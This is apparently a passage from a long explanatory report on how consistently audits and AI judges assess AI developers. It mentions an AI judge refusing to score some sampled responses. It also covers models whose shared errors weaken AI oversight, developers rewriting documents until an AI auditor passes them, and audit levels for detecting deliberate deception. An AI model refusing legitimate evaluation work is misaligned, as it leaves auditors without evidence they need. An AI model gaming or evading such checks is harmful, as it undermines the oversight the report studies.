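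How the team collected the evidence had a larger effect than who scored it. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, and the average company scored 37. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Wan and colleagues explain that companies used these reports to publish information they had not disclosed before, on an average of 16.6 indicators. The higher scores therefore reflected greater openness, not just the change in method. But some of the information must have existed in 2023, when even careful scorers could not have found it in public documents.

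A grader who judges a company's governance from outside and finds no mention of a release gate can't tell whether the company has none or has never described it.

The criteria also changed. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy in the latest edition, in which the average score fell back to 41. Stricter criteria may therefore explain some of Meta's 29-point drop. But Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by only two to six points under the same criteria, which suggests that much of Meta's drop reflects changes in what it discloses.

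### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

A New York City law allows a more direct comparison of two assessors. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post a summary of the results online. These bias audits are statistical tests, not governance audits, but a city agency checks whether employers comply with the law, and in 2025 state auditors repeated some of those checks.

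The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

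Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for these audits and found 44 reports covering 116 of them. They identified problems including missing demographic data, unclear pooling of data and questionable use of test data. Each problem leaves a choice that could change the result.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women, and rejects another 40 applicants who did not state their sex. An auditor who leaves out those 40 will report an impact ratio of 0.82, but if all 40 were women, the true ratio is 0.59. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could be below 0.8 once they considered the possible effects of missing data.

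Pooling can hide a problem in a similar way. Two employers might use the same tool, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. If both select 50 men, but one selects 35 women and the other 50, their ratios are 0.7 and 1. An auditor who combines the data gets 0.85, although women fare much worse at the first employer. Two auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool without either making an arithmetic error. Published audits can show that auditors have this freedom, but not how often two of them would disagree about the same data.

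Employers also help decide whether an audit happens at all. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law. But an employer that decides its tool is exempt publishes nothing, so an outsider can't easily tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

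In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a critical audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and identified at least 17 potential cases.

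The summary does not show how the 17 cases were spread across the 32 companies. If each case concerned a different company, the two reviews could have agreed on at most 16 companies, which would be 50% agreement and a kappa of about 0.06, hardly better than chance. If several cases concerned the same company, agreement would be higher, but the city would still have missed most of what the Comptroller's staff found.

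The Comptroller called the 17 cases potential violations, so some may turn out not to be violations. The staff who found them were auditing the agency and had good reason to look for things it had missed. But according to DLA Piper, the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it assessed possible violations. This suggests that the two reviews differed mainly in thoroughness rather than interpretation of the law. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including one to adopt written procedures for consistent handling.

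In the American hospital re-inspections, a fault might have appeared between the two visits. Both reviews here covered published documents, which should change only if someone edits or replaces them. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some employers and auditors did replace an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so a second reviewer needs a saved copy of what the first one saw. Saving a copy is even more important when reviewing AI developers, which can revise a safety framework several times between audits.

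### Audits that cover different things

Audits of AI systems in general have much less in common than the bias audits, which at least share a set of required statistics. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Such an audit of a medical chatbot might consider both the model and how hospital staff use the chatbot.

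About two-thirds of the documents proposed or described an audit method without applying an existing one, and the proposals included more than 28 approaches, from scorecards to simulations. Two auditors who picked different approaches might examine different parts of the same system. They might also understand their job differently, since Davis and colleagues found that people's roles in these audits often depart from what is expected of an independent auditor. The literature search ended in November 2024, so the review does not cover later proposals, such as those by Brundage and colleagues and by Homewood and colleagues.

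The reviewers agreed on whether to include 82% of the first 50 documents they screened, and then met after every 100 documents to settle conflicts. They disagreed this often even though they had written the selection rules together, so auditors from different firms are unlikely to share a definition of the system they are auditing.

The law does not always settle which company is responsible. The EU's AI Act gives different duties to a company that supplies a general-purpose model and to one that builds it into a product. Davis and colleagues cite legal research which found that the Act leaves unclear how much the second company can modify the model before further duties apply. Suppose a bank adapts a developer's model to assess loan applications. Two auditors who agree on the facts could still reach opposite verdicts on the bank, because one might hold it responsible for testing the changed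 model while the other might think this was still the developer's job.

### Two teams inside one AI developer

None of these assessments was a blind double audit of an AI developer's governance, in which two teams examine the same company from the inside without seeing each other's findings. Most of the graders read the same public documents, so their scores have the same limitation as the vignette studies.

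Access to an AI company would be harder to arrange than access to a hospital or a school. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments of AI companies relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that allowed deeper access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and these developers could influence what the assessors examined, when they examined it, and what they published. If one team could interview engineers and the other could not, a difference between their verdicts would be partly due to their contracts. Both teams would need the same rights of access, even if they used them differently.

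They would also need to report on each requirement separately. If two teams each judged 40 requirements and agreed on 32, the agreement rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 90%. The interval assumes the requirements are independent, which is not quite true, and the result would apply to only one company and one pair of teams. But separate reporting would show which requirements the teams disagreed about.

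Cost should not be the main obstacle to a second audit. At $1 million, it would cost even the smallest developer covered by the Illinois law less than 0.2% of one year's revenue. But the developer would have to let a second group of outsiders read its confidential records and accept that the two reports might contradict each other.

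## AI models as auditors

A second human team might charge an AI developer $1 million, but a second reading of its documents by an AI model costs almost nothing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three models to score the public documentation of 50 AI models under 23 headings, with a majority vote on each, for less than $3 in total. By contrast, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that assessing one AI system's compliance with the EU's AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500.

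A regulator could give one model the same criteria for every company and run it as often as needed. The model could also read every record instead of a sample, and *Who Audits Whom* notes that some audit teams already use AI agents to do this. A model can open all six release files, while two human auditors who each open two of them will often see different evidence.

Someone still has to choose the criteria an AI auditor applies. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the most transparent developers, at about 80%. In the same month, Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score in their index. The first scorecard gives 45% of its marks to safety tests and severe risks, while the second covers data and computing power much more extensively. Running either scorecard repeatedly would not bring their results closer together.

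### Stable verdicts and unstable reasons

An AI judge is a model that assesses text against criteria. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested four AI judges on two simulated human resources tools, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes career statements. The tools produced 320 texts from invented employee profiles. Each judge answered yes-or-no questions about whether a text followed its instructions, and repeated every assessment 90 times.

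Verdict stability, the share of repeat runs in which a judge gave the same answer to the same question about the same text, averaged more than 99%. It measures how consistent each judge was, not whether the four judges agreed with one another or whether any of them was right.

To measure reasoning stability, Shergadwala extracted the core of each written justification, such as a number or a quotation, and used software to group matching ones. The score is the share of runs in the largest group. For example, a judge that counted 185 words in 18 of 90 runs, and any other number less often, would score 20%. The average score was 19% on the rule that a performance review must not exceed 200 words, and above 90% when judges had to find particular items in the text, such as an employee's skills.

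A judge that miscounts words can still reach the right verdict, because a 150-word review passes whether the judge counts 140 or 160. The same error could change the verdict on a review near the limit, and anyone who checks the audit record will find the wrong count. The low scores on questions of style are less worrying, because a judge that cites "transform" as action-oriented language in one run and "lead" in the next may simply have found two good examples.

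Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can verify. At the AI company, a short program could compare the signature and launch dates in all six files. The model would then only have to judge whether the message thread amounts to approval.

### Identical requests, different rankings

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use an AI judge as a measuring instrument and decided in advance how consistent it had to be. Two versions failed to meet that standard. The project made 52,988 requests, but its main results are based on far fewer cases.

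In the first test, the judge estimated the chance that each of four partly finished solutions to an arithmetic problem would end in the right answer. The researchers ranked the solutions by these estimates, repeated the exercise and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.40, when at least 0.90 was required. In the second test, a judge ranked ten candidates, and the researchers sent 100 identical requests again at least a day later. Only 78 rankings were unchanged, short of the required 99.

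These results overstate the judge's unreliability, because many of the cases gave it almost nothing to rank. In about 84% of the arithmetic problems, the four solutions were all correct or all wrong. The judge's estimates typically moved by less than one percentage point between runs, but the gaps between solutions were often far smaller than that. In the second test, the top choice stayed the same 95 times out of 100. The judge was unreliable mainly when ranking options that were nearly equal, which is still a problem for a company close to a pass mark.

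Rankings changed about as often within an afternoon as they did after a day's wait. The likely cause is that providers process many customers' requests together, which slightly alters the calculations. Zhu and Zhang found similar instability at four providers, and nothing in the technical information returned with each answer revealed it. An auditor who records only the name of the model she used can't be sure that others can reproduce her result.

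Narrow questions seem safer than rankings. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) had a model score AI developers' documents on five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a document gives a figure an outsider could verify. They repeated 230 of the assessments twice, and all 457 responses they received matched the original scores. Where answers vary, an auditor can take a majority vote over several runs, though *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds little gain after about 20 runs. Repeated runs will not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

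### Models compared with human experts

The test by Marino and colleagues comes closest to a compliance audit. They used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, and steered about two-thirds of them towards a breach of the EU's AI Act. Three legal experts then scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the Act. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of their agreement, was 0.65. One credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Two experts with opposite leanings caused much of the disagreement, and without them alpha would have been 0.79.

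Ten models scored the same excerpts. Their agreement with the experts' median score, measured by a weighted kappa, ranged from 0.62 to 0.86. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The median of three people is steadier than any one of them, so this does not prove that the model was more consistent than the experts. The excerpts may also have been easier than real documents, since the model that wrote them was told what to get wrong. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

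Some of the models were lenient. For example, o3 mini scored 54% of excerpts higher than the median expert did and only 2% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh, it became less lenient but matched the experts less well overall.

Other comparisons between models and people have had mixed results. In the study by Xu and colleagues, two human annotators gave the same score in 79% of 80 cases, while the model matched a human in 69%. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) asked five models to rate the similarity of pairs of AI policy documents from 0 to 5. Three experts largely agreed with each other, but the models' scores differed from theirs by one to two points on average. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, found that a model graded documents much more generously than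 trained raters did. The model's kappa with the raters was −0.40 and −0.21, although the raters' kappa with each other was only 0.21. Good agreement on one task is therefore weak evidence of good agreement on another, and regulators would have to test a model on their own criteria.

Written guidance can reduce disagreement, as it may have done among the food inspectors in King County. In *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) scored the transparency of 39 models by hand and with an AI agent. The two sets of scores differed on 27.4% of items. After the team corrected errors and wrote notes on the recurring disagreements, the scores differed on 16.2%. The team also revised the manual scores, and describes the change as a gain in consistency rather than accuracy.

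Models also sometimes decline to answer. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes AI judges that agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but one judge refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. A developer's safety tests might include instructions for making a nerve agent, so refusals could leave out the evidence that an auditor most needs to assess.

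### Models that make the same mistakes

Two AI judges can agree very closely. In *SciIntBench* (2026), judges from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same verdict on 96.3% of about 20,500 responses to requests involving research integrity, with a kappa of 0.94. But if models tend to make the same mistakes, a panel of them protects against errors less well than the same number of independent judges would.

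*Who Audits Whom* cites a finding from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) that nine AI judges carried roughly two independent votes. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

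Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible minority readings. They are still a problem for an auditor, because if every model reads "working process" in the same unusual way, their agreement will make that reading look settled.

Newer models don't remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked several panels to choose the better of two answers in the same 400 cases:

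| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five small open models** | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| **GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5** | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| **All of the above** | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three judges from different developers were the most accurate, but a vote among them was barely better than a single judge. Adding weaker models made the errors less alike without improving the vote. On 300 cases about safety, the same three judges averaged only 71% accuracy, and their errors were just as correlated. Some of the overlap may come from faulty reference answers, which would make accurate judges look wrong on the same cases.

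Earlier research supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both find that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The first also finds that models from the same developer overlap more than models from different developers, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among the leading models. Using a second AI judge from another company is therefore a sensible but weak precaution.

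Looking inside the models has not solved the problem of shared errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Probes reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The share fell because the probes were more accurate, but their errors overlapped at least as much as those of the written answers.

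An AI developer may also use its own model to draft the release files that the auditor's model reads. If both models come from the same family, the auditor's model may overlook what the developer's model left out.

### What a model could take over

A model could apply one reading of the criteria to every company and describe the same fault in the same words each time. Its strictness would also be easier to measure, because researchers could run it on hundreds of cases with known answers in a day, while comparing the strictness of human auditors would take decades of audits. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects on each line of a checklist. Researchers can measure these error rates for items with clear answers, such as the date of a signature, but for the question of whether a safety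 team has enough authority, people would first have to agree on the answers. The model would also need to be tested again whenever its provider updated it.

If an AI auditor is supposed to read every file, there must also be proof that it did. *Who Audits Whom* describes a verification service that had to exclude 82 of 3,413 public web addresses because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 cases it had stopped exactly at its size limit. An AI auditor that stopped halfway through a log could likewise produce an authentic record and still miss the research model that bypassed the release gate.

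The choice of documents can matter more than the choice of judge. When Xu and colleagues used only model cards, the summary pages that developers publish with their models, they found 14 large declines in disclosure between releases and 7 large improvements. When they added the documents linked to those cards and kept the same judge and questions, the trend reversed, with 7 declines and 16 improvements. Wan and colleagues found AI agents useful for locating information about companies, but still reviewed every item themselves.

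None of these studies tested whether a model could find out what a company has not written down. The compliance professionals Marino and colleagues interviewed described long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, which a single reading of a document leaves out. A model that reads all six release files will find the late signature, but it will learn that the chief executive had told her the launch date would not move only if somebody wrote that down and the company handed it over.

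Marino and colleagues warn that companies could also tailor their documents to the model. If a developer knows which model the auditor uses, it can test draft after draft in private. Suppose the model wrongly passes a weak safety procedure 10% of the time, and each rewrite gets an independent result. After ten drafts, the developer has a 65% chance that at least one has passed. Keeping the model and its instructions secret would make this harder, but would also prevent the company from checking how the auditor reached its verdict. Auditors could rely more on records that are hard to rewrite, such as system logs from before the audit, and compare them with the written procedure.

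## Accreditation and oversight of the auditors

Anyone who relies on an audit, whether a person or an AI model did the work, has to decide how far to trust the auditor. In ISO certification, accreditation is supposed to help with that decision. ISO publishes a standard, a certification body audits companies against it, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. UKAS is the accreditation body in the United Kingdom, and ANAB is one of several in the United States. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, so that a customer in one country can rely on a certificate from another.

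An auditor of the AI company could therefore work under several layers of supervision. Her supervisors would seldom find out that a colleague would have treated the late signature differently, because accreditation bodies don't normally send a second auditor to the same company.

### How accreditation bodies check auditors

Assessors from the accreditation body begin at the certification body's office. They look at how it trains auditors, how it handles conflicts of interest and who decides on certificates, and they read the files of some completed audits. An assessor who reads the AI company's audit file can ask why the auditor graded the late signature as minor. But if the auditor never opened the sixth release file, her report won't mention the signature, and the assessor won't know to ask about it.

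Assessors also accompany auditors on some visits, called witnessed audits. A witness could notice that an auditor had opened only two of six files. But if assessors witness four audits a year at a body with 40 auditors, they will see each auditor about once in ten years, and the auditor will probably be more careful than usual that day. The witness also judges the auditor's method more than the verdict, as do the observers who now accompany hospital accreditors in the US.

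In peer evaluation, a team from other countries examines the accreditation body itself and may watch its assessors at work. The team can expose a lax accreditation body, but it is even further removed from the release files. The last resort, suspending or withdrawing recognition, is a sensible threat against a body that sells certificates without proper audits. It does not help when two careful auditors read "working process" differently, since neither has broken a rule.

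### What the standards require

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, requires each body to define the knowledge and skills its auditors need, check that they have them, and monitor their work through reports, client feedback and periodic observation on site. The body may not sell advice on management systems. Although audits are supposed to be consistent, the body does not have to give two auditors the same evidence or measure how often its auditors agree.

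ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. According to IEC (2025), following them supports "the demonstration of competence, consistency and reliability". The contents list in ISO/IEC (2025) has headings for impartiality, competence, audit time, appeals and complaints, but none for agreement between auditors. Nearly half of the document's roughly 31 pages concern audit time. The sections on conducting audits, certification decisions and surveillance all begin on the same page, so they can add little to the general standard.

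The pages on audit time are still useful, because a required minimum limits how much money a certification body can save by shortening its audits. But two auditors with the same number of days can examine different files.

Competence rules are less certain to produce agreement. BSI (2025), which publishes the British edition, explains that a new certification market needs specific competence criteria. These should exclude people who don't know what a release gate is, but in the English hospital study, inspectors still disagreed about a case from their own field of expertise.

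ISO says the new standard ensures consistent audits, but there is no published evidence of that yet. Accreditation might help indirectly, by making certification bodies hold calibration meetings or review one another's reports. But a certification body can meet all the requirements without knowing whether its auditors agree.

### High scores before two outbreaks

No study seems to have tested whether accredited auditors agree with one another more than unaccredited ones do, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. The South African certification bodies described earlier were all accredited but interpreted the same audit guidance differently. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had to renew their certification every two years but still reported false readings.

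The Peanut Corporation of America case is often cited as a failure of private auditing. In 2008 an auditing firm paid by the company rated its plant in Georgia "superior". Within a year, investigators had linked the company's peanuts to a salmonella outbreak that made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. The auditor specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts were prone to salmonella. Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006, and rejected it as a supplier both times.

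In July 2011 an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, a score of 96% days before the first illnesses in a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. He noted that the farm put no antimicrobial in its wash water, but the score still counted as "superior". A different auditor from the same firm had given the farm 95% the year before, but this close agreement did not prevent the outbreak. The farm had changed its packing equipment between the audits, so the 2010 score may have been less misleading than the 2011 score.

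In both cases the firms used their own audit criteria, so the failures are better evidence about private auditing than about accreditation under ISO rules. The cases also became famous because people died, and two such outbreaks can't be used to calculate how often a high score is wrong. They do show two ways an audit can fail. A competence rule might have kept a produce specialist from auditing the peanut plant, but it would not have helped at Jensen Farms, where the auditor saw the problem and the scoring gave it too little weight.

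### What inspections of financial auditors find

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Its inspectors choose most audits by risk and some at random, then read the files and question the auditors. The most serious ordinary finding is that a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

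Inspectors made such a finding in 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest US firms, the share fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

Some of the companies counted in the 39% may have had correct accounts, because an auditor can reach the right opinion on too little evidence. For example, she might approve the AI company's release gate without opening the files, and the gate might happen to work. The inspectors also pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits may be lower. Because they review the first firm's work instead of auditing the company again, they can't tell how often a second firm would have given a different opinion.

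Better evidence that oversight matters comes from countries that once barred PCAOB inspections. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, reported in 2016 that foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, and disclosed more weaknesses in clients' internal controls, than those it could not. So oversight probably makes auditors stricter. Whether it also makes them more alike is a separate question, as it was after the joint visits in Seattle and King County.

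### A proposal for AI auditors

The PCAOB is also the main model for the oversight that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. Their system starts with four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Length | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
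| **2, moderate** | At least several months | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled |
| **3, high** | Several years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| **4, very high** | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks |

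The first level was achievable when they wrote. They thought the third might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only with significant investment. Either level could cost several million dollars a year.

Stating the level would prevent some false disagreements. An auditor at level 1 examines one system, so she could approve the AI company's public model without contradicting a colleague at level 3 who finds the research model that bypassed the gate. But two auditors at the same level could still disagree. One example of a level 2 conclusion is that auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". For the sixth release, that conclusion depends on whether the auditor counts the message thread as following the gate.

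Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund and publish independent analysis of audit quality. They suggest measuring inter-rater reliability, whether a report contains enough detail for someone with similar access to reproduce it, and how much auditing capacity exists. They would like public reports at least every quarter.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke their accreditation. A government would have final approval of the standards, but the nonprofit could pay more than a government agency and so compete for experts. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for any one country or industry to control the nonprofit.

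They suggest, as one inspection method, having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat an audit. Unlike a shared folder, this would test every step of the audit, but it would produce results slowly. If the overseer repeated a fifth of the yearly audits of 12 developers, it would have 12 comparisons after five years. Agreement in 10 of them would give a 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate of about 55% to 95%. Comparing individual findings would again be more informative.

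Accreditation would have tiers. Every accredited auditor would need a foundation in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialties. The suggested specialties are technical, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and capability testing. They don't include governance, although Brundage and colleagues consider governance expertise essential. Nothing beyond the foundation tier would therefore certify an auditor's ability to judge whether a safety team can stop a launch. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, and academics could train as auditors to increase the number available.

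A small market also makes independence difficult. In other fields, a client that pays more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. If two firms split 12 developers equally and had no other clients, each developer would pay, on average, about 17% of its auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditing may need a higher threshold, and they want the field to move away from having audited companies pay their auditors directly.

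### Box-ticking and auditor shopping

Brundage and colleagues warn that their system could fail if its standards are too rigid or too loose. Rigid standards could turn into "procedural box-ticking that misses actual risks", because companies aim at whatever auditors measure. AI also changes within months, while traditional standards take years to update. Loose standards let companies look for a favourable auditor and let auditors cut corners.

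A company can shop for a favorable verdict even when every auditor is honest and none is unusually lenient. Suppose a company's release gate doesn't work, and each auditor has a 30% chance of passing it anyway. A company that can quietly try three auditors has a 66% chance of finding at least one who will pass it. The more auditors disagree, the wider the range of verdicts the company can choose from. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) warns of a similar problem with standards, where a patchwork of unofficial industry frameworks brings inconsistency and lets firms shop between them.

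Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the goals general and durable and letting the practices change. They also want auditors to be free to choose their methods and widen the scope when something looks wrong. This freedom would help an auditor who hears about the research model halfway through her visit. But ISO 9001 auditors have similar freedom and seem to vary a lot in how they work. Auditors can still agree when goals are general if they interpret them the same way, as in the Australian nursing homes. AI auditors could develop a shared interpretation with a published collection of decided cases like the late signature.

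Flexible methods also make audits harder to compare, unless auditors record what they planned to do and what they changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting the questions and the criteria for success in advance where possible, and documenting the work so that another auditor could repeat it.

### AEF-1 and the conditions for independence

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025, is the closest thing so far to a professional standard for AI evaluators. It covers technical evaluations, not governance audits, but many of the same organisations could end up doing both. According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), an evaluator must have enough access, computing power and time, and must control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. Access must at least include the ability to put open-ended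 queries to the model.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, says it applies the standard by asking for versions of a model without safety filters, stating which versions it received, and reporting when its access was insufficient. It also says it discloses its funding and never accepts money that depends on the result. Developers can see a report before publication and point out confidential information, but can't remove unfavourable findings.

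These conditions should make evaluations easier to compare. If two evaluators disagree, a reader can see whether they tested the same version with the same tools. But the conditions apply to one evaluation at a time and don't include a comparison with a second evaluator. They also depend on the evaluator getting access. Adan and colleagues consider access the more basic problem. In three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes, they found that the institutes in charge also ran the models. Kenya's institute contributed data and later designed tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute in that position could not repeat the test to check the result.

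The network has since completed its first best-practice guidance, which UK AISI, a member, expects to make evaluations more comparable. Like AEF-1, the guidance is about testing models.

### Who should do the auditing

In a 2024 paper based on nine auditing regimes in other industries, Merlin Stein and colleagues argued that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical model tests that need deep access, and that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. They thought private firms under public supervision could handle governance audits more efficiently, because other industries already have such audits. Public auditors would not have to please a client, but neither did the King County food inspectors, who still often disagreed.

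Another approach relies on outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop where experts called for legal protection and standard practices for people who test AI systems independently. Researchers who probe a model may lose their accounts or face legal threats. Brundage and colleagues also support protection, provided that researchers follow responsible disclosure practices. Outsiders can't read release files, so they can't replace a governance auditor. But they can sometimes show that an auditor was wrong, for example by finding a dangerous flaw in a model that passed through a supposedly working gate, which agreement between two auditors would not have revealed.

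In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare the way companies choose and pay their evaluators with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get the top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. They propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrator would select and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not choose a replacement. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

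A company that disputes a finding could have a second group of evaluators review it. Companies will mostly dispute bad results, so these reviews would correct overly harsh findings more often than overly lenient ones. The fund would also set aside money for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block the repeats. The repeats are more likely than the reviews to catch overly lenient findings.

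Kalkar and colleagues also recommend proficiency testing, which forensic laboratories already use. A testing organisation gives practitioners cases with known answers and, where possible, hides them among routine work. A fake AI developer would be very hard to hide among real ones, but an overseer could easily send the folder with the six release files to every accredited auditor once a year. If 21 of 30 auditors accepted the message thread and nine did not, two auditors picked at random would agree only 57% of the time. The overseer would then know that the criterion needed rewriting, without having to judge any auditor incompetent.

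Agreement on such a test could still reflect a shared blind spot. Kalkar and colleagues cite concerns that evaluators and AI company staff move in the same social circles and think alike about risk.

### The law in late 2026

Illinois is still alone among US states in requiring these audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the frontier laws in California and New York do not. Kalkar and colleagues list eight enacted or proposed US measures on AI auditors and verifiers, and the five most relevant differ on two basic points:

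| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditors? |
|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** (enacted July 2026) | Yes, every year from 2028 | No named authority |
| **California SB 813** (enacted September 2026) | No | Government Operations Agency |
| **Connecticut HB 5222** (enacted May 2026) | No, voluntary pilot | Department of Consumer Protection |
| **FRONTIER AI Act** (bill in Congress) | Yes, every six months | Department of Commerce |
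| **Great American AI Act** (draft in Congress) | Yes, twice a year | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

Illinois requires audits but has no body to accredit the auditors. California will have one, but audits there will not be compulsory. A separate California law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which will identify the auditors but not show whether they reach the same verdicts.

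The Illinois law requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and to assess the developer's internal controls, according to Levi and colleagues. Under the law, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, payment can't depend on the result, and the lead auditor must sign the report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must also give the auditor all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. This should reduce disagreements caused by unequal access. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who has no agreed AI auditing standards to follow.

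None of the eight summaries by Kalkar and colleagues includes a requirement to measure agreement between auditors. The FRONTIER AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem, because it would have a federal centre develop evaluation standards. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. A regulator could not learn from either measure whether two licensed verifiers would reach the same conclusion about the same company.

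EU law relies more on public authorities. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts. Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft rules that would let evaluators inspect a model's weights and have the same access as the developer's employees. Some high-risk AI products need an assessment by a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has approved. The Act provides for a group in which notified bodies coordinate their work. This could encourage consistent readings of the rules, though the Act doesn't require anyone to test whether it does.

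The Digital Services Act is a closer European parallel to the Illinois audits, as Cooley (2026) points out. It requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. For each obligation, the auditor must conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", a scale the Illinois law lacks. Outsiders can therefore at least compare verdicts under the European law item by item.

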